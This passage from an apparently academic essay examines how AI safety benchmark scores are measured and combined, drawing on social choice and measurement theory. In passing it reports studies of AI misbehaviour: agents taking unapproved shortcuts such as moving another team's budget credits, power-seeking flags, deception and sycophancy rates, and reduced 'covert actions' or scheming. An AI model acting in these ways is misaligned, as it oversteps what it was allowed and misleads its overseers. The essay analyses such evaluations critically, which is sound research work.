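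*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) addresses some of these problems through the design of its benchmark. Agents are given seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a specific shortcut, such as moving credits from another team's budget without approval. Programs check the state of the system to see whether the agent took the shortcut, so the main labels do not depend on a judge's reading of its motives. The benchmark records task completion separately, which makes it easier to tell restraint from failure. Two of the eight versions of each task permit the shortcut, but it is useful in only one of those two. Comparing them tests whether an agent takes the shortcut because it helps.

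Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the cases. The rate was 15.7 percentage points higher when the official route was blocked than in the baseline version. Each version had 210 attempts, so the blocked one produced at least 33 of the 86 cases, and the rate across the other versions was at most 3.6%. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn against directly comparing rates from benchmarks that define and count the behaviour differently. The difference between the 5.1% here and the 1.8% that SysAdmin's judge flagged is therefore not evidence that the models in one study seek more power than those in the other.

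## Single overall safety scores

Benchmarks that define bad behaviour differently produce rates that testers should not compare directly, yet an overall safety score averages such rates together. The usual procedure is to convert each benchmark's results to a common range, such as 0 to 1, give each benchmark a weight and take the weighted mean. If $x_i(A)$ is model A's result on benchmark $i$, $n_i$ the conversion and $w_i$ the weight, the composite is

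$$S(A) = \sum_i w_i\, n_i\bigl(x_i(A)\bigr).$$

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) runs a well-known example, a leaderboard that it introduced in *HELM Safety* (2024). HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and AnthropicRedTeam test how models respond to harmful requests. BBQ tests for social bias, and XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that look harmful. These are the scores for six models in November 2025, as listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025):

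| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
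| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

The averages are plain means, so every benchmark has the same weight. HarmBench has the most influence on differences between the averages, because its scores differ by up to 0.58, while scores on the other four differ by at most 0.08. It accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4.

BBQ's score is the share of correct answers. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) reports that for harmful requests, HELM Safety averages the grades that two judge models give on a five-point rubric. Comparing the averages in the table therefore assumes that the steps between grades are equal. Concluding that "GPT-5 is the safest overall" also requires a reason to treat one point on HarmBench as worth one point on BBQ.

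### Means and units

Economists who build environmental indices have the same problem. Welsch gives an example from the Netherlands in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide pollution fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus pollution rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The mean of the two numbers fell from 258 to 255. But if phosphorus is expressed as the amount of nitrogen that would do the same damage, which is ten times as large, the mean rises from 1,635 to 1,650.

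The geometric mean, the square root of the product, falls either way: from 253.5 to 249.0 in the original units and from 801.6 to 787.4 with nitrogen. To see why, suppose we multiply each component $i$ by its own positive constant $\alpha_i$. With $n$ components, every geometric mean is multiplied by the same number, $(\alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_n)^{1/n}$, so the order cannot change. The difference between two arithmetic means becomes

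$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \alpha_i\,(a_i - b_i),$$

which can change sign whenever each model is ahead on some component. MACHIAVELLI's power-seeking sum has this defect.

Geometric means suit ratio scales with independent units, but a model with no failures on one safety benchmark gets a geometric mean failure rate of zero, however often it fails on others. The ranking of two models can also depend on whether the tester counts failures or successes. Suppose model A fails 1% of jailbreak tests and 40% of honesty tests, while model B fails 10% of each. A ranks first by the geometric mean of the failure rates (6.3% against 10%) but second by the geometric mean of the success rates (77% against 90%).

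Latent-trait estimates are even harder to combine, since at best each has an interval scale with its own zero and unit. Suppose a composite of two traits ranks model A above model B when A scores higher on the first trait and B on the second. Take any other pair, C and D, where C scores higher on the first trait and D on the second. We can turn A's scores into C's and B's into D's by changing the zero and unit of each trait's scale. If such changes don't affect the composite's order, it must also rank C above D. The composite therefore follows the first trait whenever the two traits disagree, which makes that trait what social choice theorists call a dictator.

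Treating two models as tied whenever each scores higher on one trait doesn't help. Suppose model A scores 2 and 0 on the two traits, B scores 1 and 1, and C scores 3 and ½. A and C would each tie with B, so a single score would have to rate all three equally, although C scores higher than A on both traits.

### Components that only rank

The same argument works for two ordinal components, because increasing relabellings include every change of zero and unit. For any larger number, the general result is the theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, apply it to benchmarks. With at least three models and two metrics, no rule for combining the metrics' rankings can meet all of these conditions:

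- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It produces a complete and transitive order.
- If every metric ranks A above B, so does the overall order.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each metric orders those two.
- No single metric always gets its way.

Ranking models by majority vote among metrics can break transitivity. On the formal logic questions of the knowledge test MMLU, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles like this in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

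Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles but makes the order of two models depend on which other models are included. On high-school world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third of 15 models, ahead of GPT-3.5. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, put Claude behind GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's rank for speed but not GPT-3.5's. Such reversals occurred in 44 subjects. Welsch observes that this matters little if the list being ranked never changes, but developers keep adding models to leaderboards.

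Under Arrow's theorem, acceptable rules can exist if some combinations of rankings never occur. For example, suppose we can arrange the models on a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and ranks the models on either side lower the further they are from it. If there is an odd number of metrics and we order them by the position of their top models, the middle metric's top model beats every other model on a majority of metrics. Any model to its left ranks below it on every metric whose top model is at the same position or further right, and these metrics are a majority. The same argument applies to models on its right.

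Gordienko and colleagues tested many small sets of models and metrics on MMLU. Majority voting gave a transitive order in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. The order was always transitive with three measures of accuracy, but only 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Metrics that measure nearly the same thing are therefore the most likely to give a consistent order. An overall safety score usually combines different things, such as refusal strictness and truthfulness, which were almost uncorrelated in the three-factor analysis of eight safety benchmarks.

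### Normalising against the pool

Min-max normalisation sets the lowest score on each benchmark to 0 and the highest to 1. This makes benchmarks with different ranges look comparable, but the result depends on which models are in the comparison. Suppose A scores 90 and 60 on two benchmarks, and B scores 80 and 70. Their plain means are equal. A third model, C, then joins them:

| C's scores | A's composite | B's composite |
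|---|---|---|
| 40 and 60 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 80 and 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

C never beats A or B on either benchmark, but it decides which of them ranks higher. If $r_i$ is the range of scores on benchmark $i$, the difference between A's and B's composites is

$$\sum_i \frac{w_i}{r_i}\,(a_i - b_i).$$

A weak model that widens the range on one benchmark reduces that benchmark's influence on everyone else's ranking.

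The same thing can happen with the HELM Safety scores. Min-max normalising the scores of the six models in the table gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an average of 0.73 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.71. Without DeepSeek R1, Claude drops to 0.68 and Gemini stays at 0.71. R1 had the lowest XSTest score, and removing it leaves Claude with the lowest. HELM's published averages don't use min-max normalisation, so they don't have this problem.

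Standardising scores by their mean and standard deviation also makes each result depend on what else is in the pool. Welsch therefore considers both methods unsuitable for comparisons over time. Fixed reference values, such as a target failure rate for each benchmark, would solve this problem, but someone has to choose them.

### The audit of HELM Safety

A composite score is easier to interpret if its components all measure one attribute. Stewart and colleagues considered whether harmful refusal, a model's tendency to decline dangerous or policy-violating requests, could be that attribute in HELM Safety. They adopted the view that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results.

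All of the five benchmarks except BBQ might measure whether models refuse harmful requests. But on three of those four, the average pass rates across 81 models were between 0.92 and 0.94, so they barely distinguished the models. Only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 0.67, left enough variation to study. The audit used 398 HarmBench items: 199 direct requests, 99 requests within a longer context and 100 requests for copyrighted text. It converted HELM's grades to pass or fail, and a response passed only if both judge models gave it the best possible grade.

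In one test, Stewart and colleagues examined how many traits are needed to predict the results. They hid a fifth of the responses, fitted item response models to the rest and predicted the hidden ones, repeating this with five different splits. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the fitted model gave to the observed response. Lower log-loss means better predictions.

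| Item response model | Log-loss |
|---|---|
| One trait, best version | 0.322 |
| Two to ten traits without assigned items | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Three traits, by type of request | 0.258 |
| Seven traits, by subject | 0.255 |

A log-loss of 0.322 corresponds to a typical probability of 72% for the actual outcome, and 0.258 to 77%. The three-trait model predicted better in all five splits. A one-trait version with two parameters per item did far worse, at 0.470. That figure is doubtful because this version includes the Rasch model as a special case yet fitted even the training data worse, which suggests that the fitting procedure failed. Three traits also predicted better than one when both used Rasch models (0.263 against 0.330), so the case for several traits doesn't depend on the doubtful figure.

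Performance on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, while performance on copyright items correlated with these at 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues point out that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. Without the copyright items, a model with two traits still predicted better than a model with one in every split, by 0.278 to 0.293. This is weaker evidence because the gain is small and the one-trait model is of the type that fitted badly before.

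The other test compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. If harmful refusal alone determined the results, models with the same estimated level of that trait should be equally likely to pass a given item, whoever built them. A method that groups models into three bands of ability found 13 items where this was not so, and a regression found 17. In conjoint measurement terms, such items threaten independence because they favour one developer's models while other items do not. When the audit matched models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests, the counts fell to 1 and 2 respectively.

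Mixing different abilities into one score could explain the original differences. But the separate estimates come from the same items they are meant to check, so they could also have absorbed real differences between developers. Models from the same developer also share training methods, which may have exaggerated the differences under the single score.

Stewart and colleagues conclude that HarmBench does not isolate a single attribute for these models, although their data are not enough to determine how many attributes there are. This finding applies to scores from HELM's judges with a strict pass mark, and HarmBench's original scoring might produce a different pattern. They allow that a composite can still rank models by overall safety, which is enough for some purposes, but it cannot show that one model is safer than another in any particular respect. The overall ranking also depends on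 the choice of weights. Copyright items make up a quarter of HarmBench and so a twentieth of the HELM average. If a model's average score on those items rose from 0 to 1, its HELM average would rise by 0.05, slightly less than the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A single scale does better for general capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted one to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using the WinoGrande benchmark to set its zero and unit. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the scale explained 81% of the variance on average. The researchers say a single number does not really capture capability, but they justify the simplification by the predictions it makes. A safety composite would need similar evidence that it predicts behaviour its components did not test.

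### Harm and severity in 210 benchmarks

The components of an overall score often lack a clear scale. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found that only 79 of 210 benchmarks (38%) explicitly base their definitions or metrics on an established framework other than regulations or social standards. Of the 36 that distinguish levels of severity, 14 give a principled justification for the levels. The other 22 rely on the authors' judgment or a language model's labels, or give no reason. The review warns that cutting a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 need not halve users' exposure to harm, and asks designers to state whether their severity levels are equally spaced.

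The review does this in its own example, a test of how chatbots respond to teenagers in mental-health crises. Experts assigned the four severity levels the values 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so the last step counts six times as much as the first. The review then multiplied severity by the shortfall in response quality and by the estimated number of conversations. For suicide attempts, this gave GPT-5.6 Sol about 14 times the potential harm of Claude Sonnet 5.

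That ratio mostly reflects the number of users. Both models gave inadequate responses in 12.5% of cases, but the review estimated about 20 times as many conversations for GPT. Claude's estimated harm per conversation was about 1.5 times GPT's. The total could help a public health agency decide where to intervene first, but it does not show which model responds better.

### Dominance, profiles and thresholds

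A tester can avoid weights by ranking one model above another only if the first is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. Neither relabelling the components nor adding a model can change this order. In the HELM Safety table, this rule ranks five of the 15 pairs. GPT-5 ranks above Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 4; Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks above R1; and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks above Grok 4. GPT-5 and Claude are unranked relative to each other because Claude did better on BBQ.

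Some of these gaps are tiny, and if the tester ignores differences of 0.01, dominance ranks nine pairs. Adding components reduces the share of pairs that dominance can rank. With five unrelated components, one model would dominate the other in only about 6% of pairs. When majority voting produces cycles, Gordienko and colleagues suggest a less demanding alternative, which is to shortlist the smallest group of models whose members all beat every model outside the group. The buyer can then choose from the shortlist according to what matters most for the intended use.

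A profile reports every component. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick both average 0.91, but Gemini leads by 0.03 on BBQ and trails by 0.02 on SimpleSafetyTests. A company that screens job applicants may care about the difference in bias, which doesn't show in the average.

A buyer can turn a profile of scores into a decision by setting a threshold for each component. Requiring 0.90 on HarmBench and 0.95 on everything else would mean accepting GPT-5 and Claude and rejecting the other four. A high score on one component then can't make up for failure on another. The drawback is that a tiny difference near a threshold can change the result. The US Air Quality Index, for example, rates each of five pollutants by its known health effects and reports the worst rating. *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs, 2025) compares air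 that rates 301 for one pollutant and 25 for the other four with air that rates 300 for all five. The index puts the first in a worse category, although the second is surely more harmful.

The index can compare pollutants because officials tied each one's scale to health effects. For example, "moderate" means 0.055 to 0.070 parts per million of ozone but 4.5 to 9.4 of carbon monoxide. Safety testers could similarly agree what failure rate on each benchmark would be a minor, serious or unacceptable problem for a given use.

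### Composites as value judgments

People who publish composite scores can defend them as a way to make a necessary choice. A company can deploy only one model for a task, and if no model is at least as good as the others on every measure, the company must weigh one kind of risk against another. A weighted score makes that trade-off explicit and applies it consistently. Welsch likewise treats an index as representing a researcher's or decision maker's value judgments, and *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers methods for ranking AI systems according to users' preferences.

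This is a good defence, and weighting is sometimes clearly better than not weighting. Roberts and colleagues describe early American figures in which carbon monoxide made up more than half of air pollution by weight. When analysts weighted each pollutant by its harmfulness, carbon monoxide's share fell to about 2%. Adding up tonnes also applied weights, because it counted a tonne of every pollutant equally, which is a poor choice for anyone concerned with health. Roberts and colleagues argue that an index should be not only meaningful but also useful for the decision at hand and seen as legitimate by the society that uses it.

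But on this defence, the composite partly measures the priorities of whoever chose the weights. Two buyers with the same test results can rank the models differently without either being mistaken. The publisher should therefore show how much the weights can change before the ranking changes. In the HELM Safety table, if the other benchmarks share the remaining weight equally, GPT-5 stays ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 unless BBQ gets more than half the total. Welsch suggests computing many indices with different normalisations and formulas, then reporting how often each conclusion holds.

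A weighted sum also assumes a constant trade-off between two risks. A hospital might accept a slightly higher rate of biased answers in return for a lower rate of dangerous ones when bias is rare, but refuse the same trade when bias is common. No fixed weights on the raw rates can represent those preferences. Testing the conjoint axioms on the hospital's choices between profiles would show whether some other additive score can represent them.

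## Whether the representational conditions are the right test

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that psychologists usually measure intelligence, anxiety and depression without the mappings that the representational theory describes. A tester might therefore ask why a deception score should meet the theory's conditions. Philosophers and social scientists have proposed several other standards, some looser and some stricter.

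### Defining a score by its procedure

The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a concept is synonymous with the set of operations for measuring it. On this view, called operationalism, a length found with rulers and a length found by timing electromagnetic pulses are strictly different quantities. Bridgman let scientists use one name for both as long as the results agree within experimental error, but urged them to recheck the agreement whenever they extend the concept to new cases.

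On an operationalist reading, a deception score from the MASK benchmark would mean only the share of its examples on which a model contradicts its own neutral answers. This makes the score clear and repeatable, and its ratios are meaningful because it is a count. Bridgman's caution about names is also useful, because Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on *SycEval* and the least on *ELEPHANT*. An operationalist would give the two scores different names and would not expect a model that does well on one to do well on the other.

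If deception is defined in terms of the test, however, the score no longer supports any claim about deception in general. A company choosing a model wants to know how it will behave in conversations that no tester has run, and the definition doesn't cover those. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that operationalism cannot define dispositions such as solubility in water. A lump of sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. A propensity to deceive is also a disposition, so a model can have it before anyone runs a test.

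Operationalism also makes every procedure reliable by definition. For example, two kinds of judge often mistook Claude 2.1's safe responses for harmful ones. If "harmful" meant "flagged by this judge", neither would have made a mistake.

Stevens promoted a milder version of operationalism in psychology, in which researchers revise their definitions when experiments give them reason to. A tester could likewise define deception by a procedure and change the procedure when it misclassifies a response. But to recognise a misclassification, the tester needs some idea of deception that doesn't come from the procedure.

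### Whether deceptiveness is a quantity

The psychologist Joel Michell takes the opposite view, that attributes have their structure whether or not anyone measures them. In *History and Philosophy of Measurement*, Michell (2004) defines measurement as the estimation of ratios between magnitudes of an attribute and a unit. These ratios exist only if the attribute has the structure that Hölder's axioms describe, and Michell (1997) calls only such attributes "quantities". If deceptiveness has an order but no ratios, then "B is half as deceptive as A" is false.

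The claim that an attribute is a quantity is an empirical hypothesis. *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (Michell, 2008) argues that Stevens's definition of measurement helped psychologists overlook this. Stevens defined measurement as assigning numerals by a rule, so any scoring procedure counts, and nobody has to investigate whether the attribute is a quantity.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh's defence of item response theory does not satisfy Michell. Textbooks usually list three assumptions behind these models: a single trait, no other systematic source of differences between people's answers, and a curve of a certain shape relating the trait to the probability of each answer. The assumption that the trait is a quantity is implicit in the curve. When a model fits the data badly, researchers usually question one of the listed assumptions rather than the implicit one.

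A good fit also proves little if researchers have discarded the items that fitted badly, because with enough effort they could build a test to fit any model. The final eight statements of the Social Sycophancy Scale, for instance, correlate strongly partly because of how its developers selected them. Michell would no longer call researchers' work pathological if they said openly that they were assuming they were measuring a quantity and that somebody should test the assumption, which a safety report could do in one sentence.

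Michell also attacks the representational theory itself in *Representational measurement theory: Is its number up?* (2021). Suppes had made explicit that numbers can represent rods only if the relations among the rods already have a matching mathematical structure. Starting from this point, Michell argues that people measure length, an attribute of the rods, rather than the rods themselves, so the system being measured already contains the positive real numbers, as ratios between lengths. Someone with a ruler therefore estimates one of these numbers instead of assigning it from outside, and Michell concludes that the theory "refutes itself".

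A defender of the theory can answer that an attribute can share the structure of the real numbers without containing them, just as a street map shares the structure of a town without being part of it. Even if Michell is right, his argument applies only to attributes with this structure, and it gives no reason to think that deceptiveness is one of them.

The dispute makes little difference to what a tester should do. The realist philosophers Brent Mundy and Chris Swoyer accept the axioms but interpret them as describing lengths themselves instead of rods. They argue that every consequence of the usual interpretation also follows from theirs. A realist who wanted to know whether deceptiveness is a quantity could therefore run the same double cancellation test. But Michell uses the word "measurement" more strictly, and holds that a method that only ranks people does not measure them. A consistent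 ranking of models would count as measurement on an ordinal scale under the representational theory, but not as measurement under Michell's.

### Modelling the measuring process

A newer group of philosophers starts from how people use instruments. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) distinguishes an instrument's indications, such as the position of a pointer, from the measurement outcome, which is a claim about the object with an associated uncertainty. Inferring the outcome from the indications requires a model of the measuring process. For example, a metal ruler expands in the heat, so an accurate length depends on a theory of thermal expansion as well as on the marks.

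The same indication can therefore lead to different outcomes. In the SysAdmin test of power-seeking, for example, GPT-5.2's eight flags correspond to a rate of 1.54% if the judge raised false alarms equally often for every system, but to a lower rate if most false alarms were for GPT-5.2. Tal fairly criticizes earlier theorists for treating measurement as constructing scales and neglecting error and calibration, since a judge's errors can reverse a ranking of AI systems even when the observed rates form a perfect order.

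On this account, measurement results must fit background theory and agree across different instruments, environments and models of the process. Nobody has to observe relations among the objects before measuring them. But a tester needs some idea of deception to judge the instruments, and needs instruments to refine that idea. Tal describes Hasok Chang's answer to this apparent circularity, which comes from the history of temperature. People began by crudely sorting things from hot to cold. Thermoscopes and then thermometers made the concept more precise, which allowed better tests of theory and then better instruments. In the mid-nineteenth century, scientists chose the expansion of air as their standard after testing how reproducible the readings were with different fluids. Testers could choose among judge models in a similar way.

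This process may not be enough for sycophancy. Anna Alexandrova, whose work Tal cites, points out that the validity of well-being questionnaires depends partly on ethical considerations. Whether a model should soften criticism to spare someone's feelings is also partly an ethical question, and agreement among instruments would not settle it.

Under this account, testers also need evidence about spacing. Sachdeva and Boudol built two hate-speech scales, one from human ratings and one from language-model ratings, that ranked comments similarly but put different distances between the questions. A statistical model that assumes a particular curve can produce numbers that look equally spaced, but instruments must also agree on the spacing.

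Tal later argued that the representational theory encourages the myths that researchers can read structure directly off raw, non-numerical data and that they can detect quantities only by constructing a structure-preserving map. Rizza agrees that these are myths but denies that the theory depends on them. In one model by Pfanzagl, for instance, people assign numbers to sounds, and the analyst uses those numbers to find out whether the sounds have an underlying structure of comparable intervals. A tester could likewise start from a judge's grades, as long as they then test the conditions for recovering intervals.

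### Axioms and noisy data

The axioms are exact but test results vary from run to run, so a single stray observation would refute an axiom if researchers made no allowance for error. *Discourse on measurement* (Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this problem held back tests of the axioms for a long time and that recent statistical work has solved much of it.

The usual solution is to apply the axioms to underlying probabilities instead of individual results. For example, a probabilistic version of transitivity requires that if judges pick A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they also pick A over C at least half the time. The tester then checks whether the data are compatible with some set of probabilities that meets the condition.

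A tester can treat double cancellation the same way, allowing for error in every comparison the axiom uses. This can take many runs of each pair, as with the invented table of three models and three prompts.

Deciding what counts as an error requires assumptions. Pedersen and colleagues give an example in which one report says that table leg $a$ is longer than leg $b$, and a later report says that $b$ is longer than $a$. If the legs stayed the same length, at least one report is wrong, but if their lengths changed, both could be right. Similarly, when a judge finds model A more deceptive on Monday and model B more deceptive on Tuesday, the judge may have erred, or a provider may have updated one of the models. Testing the same version and configuration of each model on both days rules out an update.

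### A library of theorems

The philosopher Conrad Heilmann proposed in 2015 treating the representational theory as a library of theorems about when numbers can represent qualitative relations. Researchers can use the theorems to form concepts, which is only one part of measuring. They can specify the conditions an attribute would have to meet, or start from an existing numerical practice and work backwards to the structure that would justify it.

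It is useful to work backwards from a safety score to the conditions that would justify it. For example, MACHIAVELLI's sum of energy, money and influence would be justified if a fixed amount of money always made up for a fixed loss of energy. Knowing this helps a designer decide whether the sum matches what "more power" should mean, even if nobody ever tests whether the condition holds. Used this way, the theory is also less of a pass-or-fail test.

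Rizza objects that this description separates the theorems from the experiments that prompted them. It also gives too much weight to structure-preserving maps, which are only one of the ways measurement theorists encode observations. And it leaves out the problem of finite data. A table of results can satisfy every axiom a researcher can check and still have no numerical representation.

The origin of the theorems is not a reason to avoid using them in the way Heilmann suggests. The point about finite data matters more in practice, because every safety test is finite, and a tester who treated the theorems as a checklist could wrongly conclude that an additive scale exists.

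Rizza also argues that the theory has different uses in different sciences. It gives little guidance to a physicist building a clock, but psychologists who study how loud sounds seem have gotten ideas for experiments from it. In 1996 Narens worked out conditions under which people's magnitude estimates would support a numerical scale. The central one is a form of commutativity, which requires that doubling a sound's apparent loudness and then tripling it give the same result as tripling it first and then doubling it. Later experiments on loudness confirmed the condition.

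Judge models are more like these listeners than like clocks. A tester could ask one to write a transcript twice as manipulative as a given one, then another three times as manipulative as that. The tester could then return to the original transcript and ask for three times first and twice second. If independent comparisons showed that the two final transcripts differed in manipulativeness, the judge's use of "twice" and "three times" would fail the condition.

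### Asking first what the concept is

Many researchers who evaluate AI begin with the concept instead of the scale. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, adapt a framework from political science with four levels:

1. The background concept, which includes everything people mean by a term.
2. The systematized concept, an explicit and specific formulation of it.
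3. The measurement instrument, such as a classifier or a set of instructions for annotators.
4. The individual measurements.

Wallach and colleagues use demeaning text as their example. A definition that mentions "dehumanizing or offensive associations" is still too broad, so they narrow it to linguistic patterns that a classifier can look for, such as equating a social group with an animal or a disease. They criticise two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, for going straight from a broad definition to an instrument. The crowdworkers who wrote the test items had to rely on their own ideas of a stereotype, which may have contradicted one another.

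Separating the levels also separates conceptual disagreements from operational ones. Users and policymakers can discuss whether flattery belongs in the definition of sycophancy, which is a conceptual question, without knowing anything about classifiers. Whether a judge recognises flattery is an operational question. For such questions, Wallach and colleagues list seven sources of evidence about validity, including whether the instrument covers every relevant aspect of the concept and whether its results resemble those of already validated instruments.

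This is the right place to start, because a perfect interval scale for the wrong concept is useless. But none of the seven sources of evidence directly tests whether the numbers have an order, equal intervals or ratios. Wallach and colleagues mention all of Stevens's original scale types but don't say how to tell which one a score has. Agreement with another instrument doesn't show this, or even that the two instruments measure the same thing. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the weight of a stack of identical blocks rises in proportion to its height, even though a balance and a ruler measure different properties.

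Vessonen argues in *Psychometrics versus Representational Theory of Measurement* that the two approaches are compatible because each deals with only part of measurement. *Representation in measurement* (2021) goes further and looks for the minimum that measurement requires of representation, while keeping the representational theory as its formal foundation.

For the three models selling used cars, a tester would first choose among the three meanings of "more deceptive". If they chose the seriousness of the lies, they could then check whether judges' comparisons of seriousness are transitive and whether they support an interval scale.

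### Scores that predict

A tester may care less about measuring an attribute than about forecasting behaviour. Researchers have defended ratings of human feelings on these grounds. People's ratings of their life satisfaction on a 10-point scale help predict whether they will quit a job or end a relationship. One group concluded that people choose these numbers "as though they sense within themselves" a reliable numerical scale.

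Safety scores have a similar defence, and it is a good one. OpenAI's simulated conversations were much better than its difficult prompts at predicting whether the rate of a misbehaviour would rise or fall after release, and finding this out did not require a representation theorem.

Pedersen and colleagues accept that life-satisfaction ratings may predict such events but reject the conclusion about an inner scale. They imagine a survey whose only question is how many Beach Boys records the respondent has bought. The answers would correlate with age and so predict arthritis and heart disease, but they would not measure an attribute called Beach Boys health. The survey would also stop predicting these diseases if the band became popular with teenagers. A safety score could fail in the same way if it relied on a pattern in current models, such as writing longer answers when they lie, that the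 next generation lacked.

Successful prediction is also poor evidence of equal spacing. As with the Rasch model, a tester can relabel the scores and refit the curve without changing any forecast. A defender could favour the numbers that make the laws simpler, as Stevens did for sensations, but different scales can give equally simple laws. Stevens found that, on ratio scales, loudness equals volume times density. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, which is just as simple, and the logarithms have different ratios.

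This matters when people use the score for more than forecasting. Suppose training reduces one model's lie rate from 20% to 10% and another's from 5% to 2%. The first model's rate fell by more percentage points, but the second model's odds of lying fell by a larger factor, about 2.6 compared with 2.25. Even if all these rates are perfect forecasts, they don't show which model's propensity to lie changed more.

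Choosing the wrong index can have serious consequences. Pedersen and colleagues describe numerous studies that compared ways of running police lineups using a flawed measure called "probative value". The studies repeatedly favoured showing witnesses one person at a time, and by 2013 a third of US police precincts did so. Later research overturned the finding using measures from signal detection theory, which separates a witness's ability to tell people apart from their willingness to pick someone.

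### Perrier's programme

Perrier proposes a measurement theory for AI that draws on most of these traditions. It would combine the representational theory with measure theory (the mathematics behind probability) and the methods of psychometrics and metrology (the science of measurement standards). Perrier includes statistical methods partly because purely axiomatic ones are too rigid for systems as complex as modern AI.

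The programme divides an AI system into five layers: hardware, system software, the trained model, its behaviour, and emergent properties such as alignment with human values. Electricity use in the bottom layer already has standard units and instruments. Deception and power-seeking belong to the upper layers, where testers have to infer attributes from patterns of behaviour. Perrier acknowledges that definitions in these layers are still changing.

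Perrier also defines an AI observable mathematically, as a function $\phi$ from the possible states of a system to the real numbers such that, for any range of values, the states that $\phi$ maps into that range form an event that observers can distinguish. This rules out scores that depend on differences nobody can detect, but little else. For example, the number of commas in a transcript would qualify as an observable.

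Perrier calls the programme's philosophical position "methodological realism". Researchers start from the hypothesis that AI systems have stable hidden attributes, and treat consistent, coherent and predictive results as evidence for them. The Beach Boys example shows that prediction alone would not be enough, so the strength of the evidence depends heavily on how strictly testers apply the consistency and coherence requirements.

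Perrier outlines the programme and leaves its formal development to later work. The outline does not test an axiom for any attribute of an AI system or explain how measurements at one layer combine with those at another. Perrier calls finding the right scale type for each attribute a major theoretical challenge and accepts that a single scale of capability may not exist. Testers could adopt one part of the programme immediately, the proposal to declare the objects, numbers, map and allowed transformations behind every claim, because they can state their assumptions before anyone has proved them.

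### Criticisms that survive a change of theory

On all of these accounts, OpenAI's thirtyfold reduction in covert actions is a sound comparison of counts. It is hard to defend on any of them as a ratio of "scheming propensity", because deception fell by a factor of only 2.2 in representative chat conversations. An operationalist would say the two procedures define two quantities. A realist would expect the ratio between two amounts of one attribute to stay the same whichever test estimates it, and a follower of Tal would expect the instruments to agree. Anyone who had used the factor of 30 to forecast deception in chat would have greatly overestimated the reduction.

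Other criticisms also don't depend on the representational theory. A success rate for one try and a success rate for 392 tries estimate different things on any theory of measurement. A ranking that reverses when sales conversations become more common is a poor guide for a company whose mix of conversations differs from the tester's. When a min-max score changes because somebody added a weak model to the leaderboard, the change gives no new information about the models already there. Errors by judge models are almost as general a problem, since only a strict operationalist can deny that they are errors, and doing so means giving up the claim that the score is about lying.

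The objection to averaging grades depends more on which account of measurement one accepts. On the representational theory, the claim that one model is "more deceptive on average" than another requires either stochastic dominance or evidence about the spacing between grades. Michell would require evidence that deceptiveness is a quantity, and Tal would require a tested model of how the judge produces its grades. An operationalist who defines the score as the mean grade needs none of this, and neither does a company that uses the mean only to predict complaints, because neither makes a claim about amounts of deceptiveness.

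The representational theory's most distinctive requirement is an observable comparison that does not come from the scores themselves. On a model-based account of measurement, a tester could accept a scale of deceptiveness without having compared any two AI models directly. "Half as deceptive" could then be true without an operation like laying rods end to end. But background theory would have to support the scale, and tests as different as MASK and a simulated house sale would have to give the same ratio.
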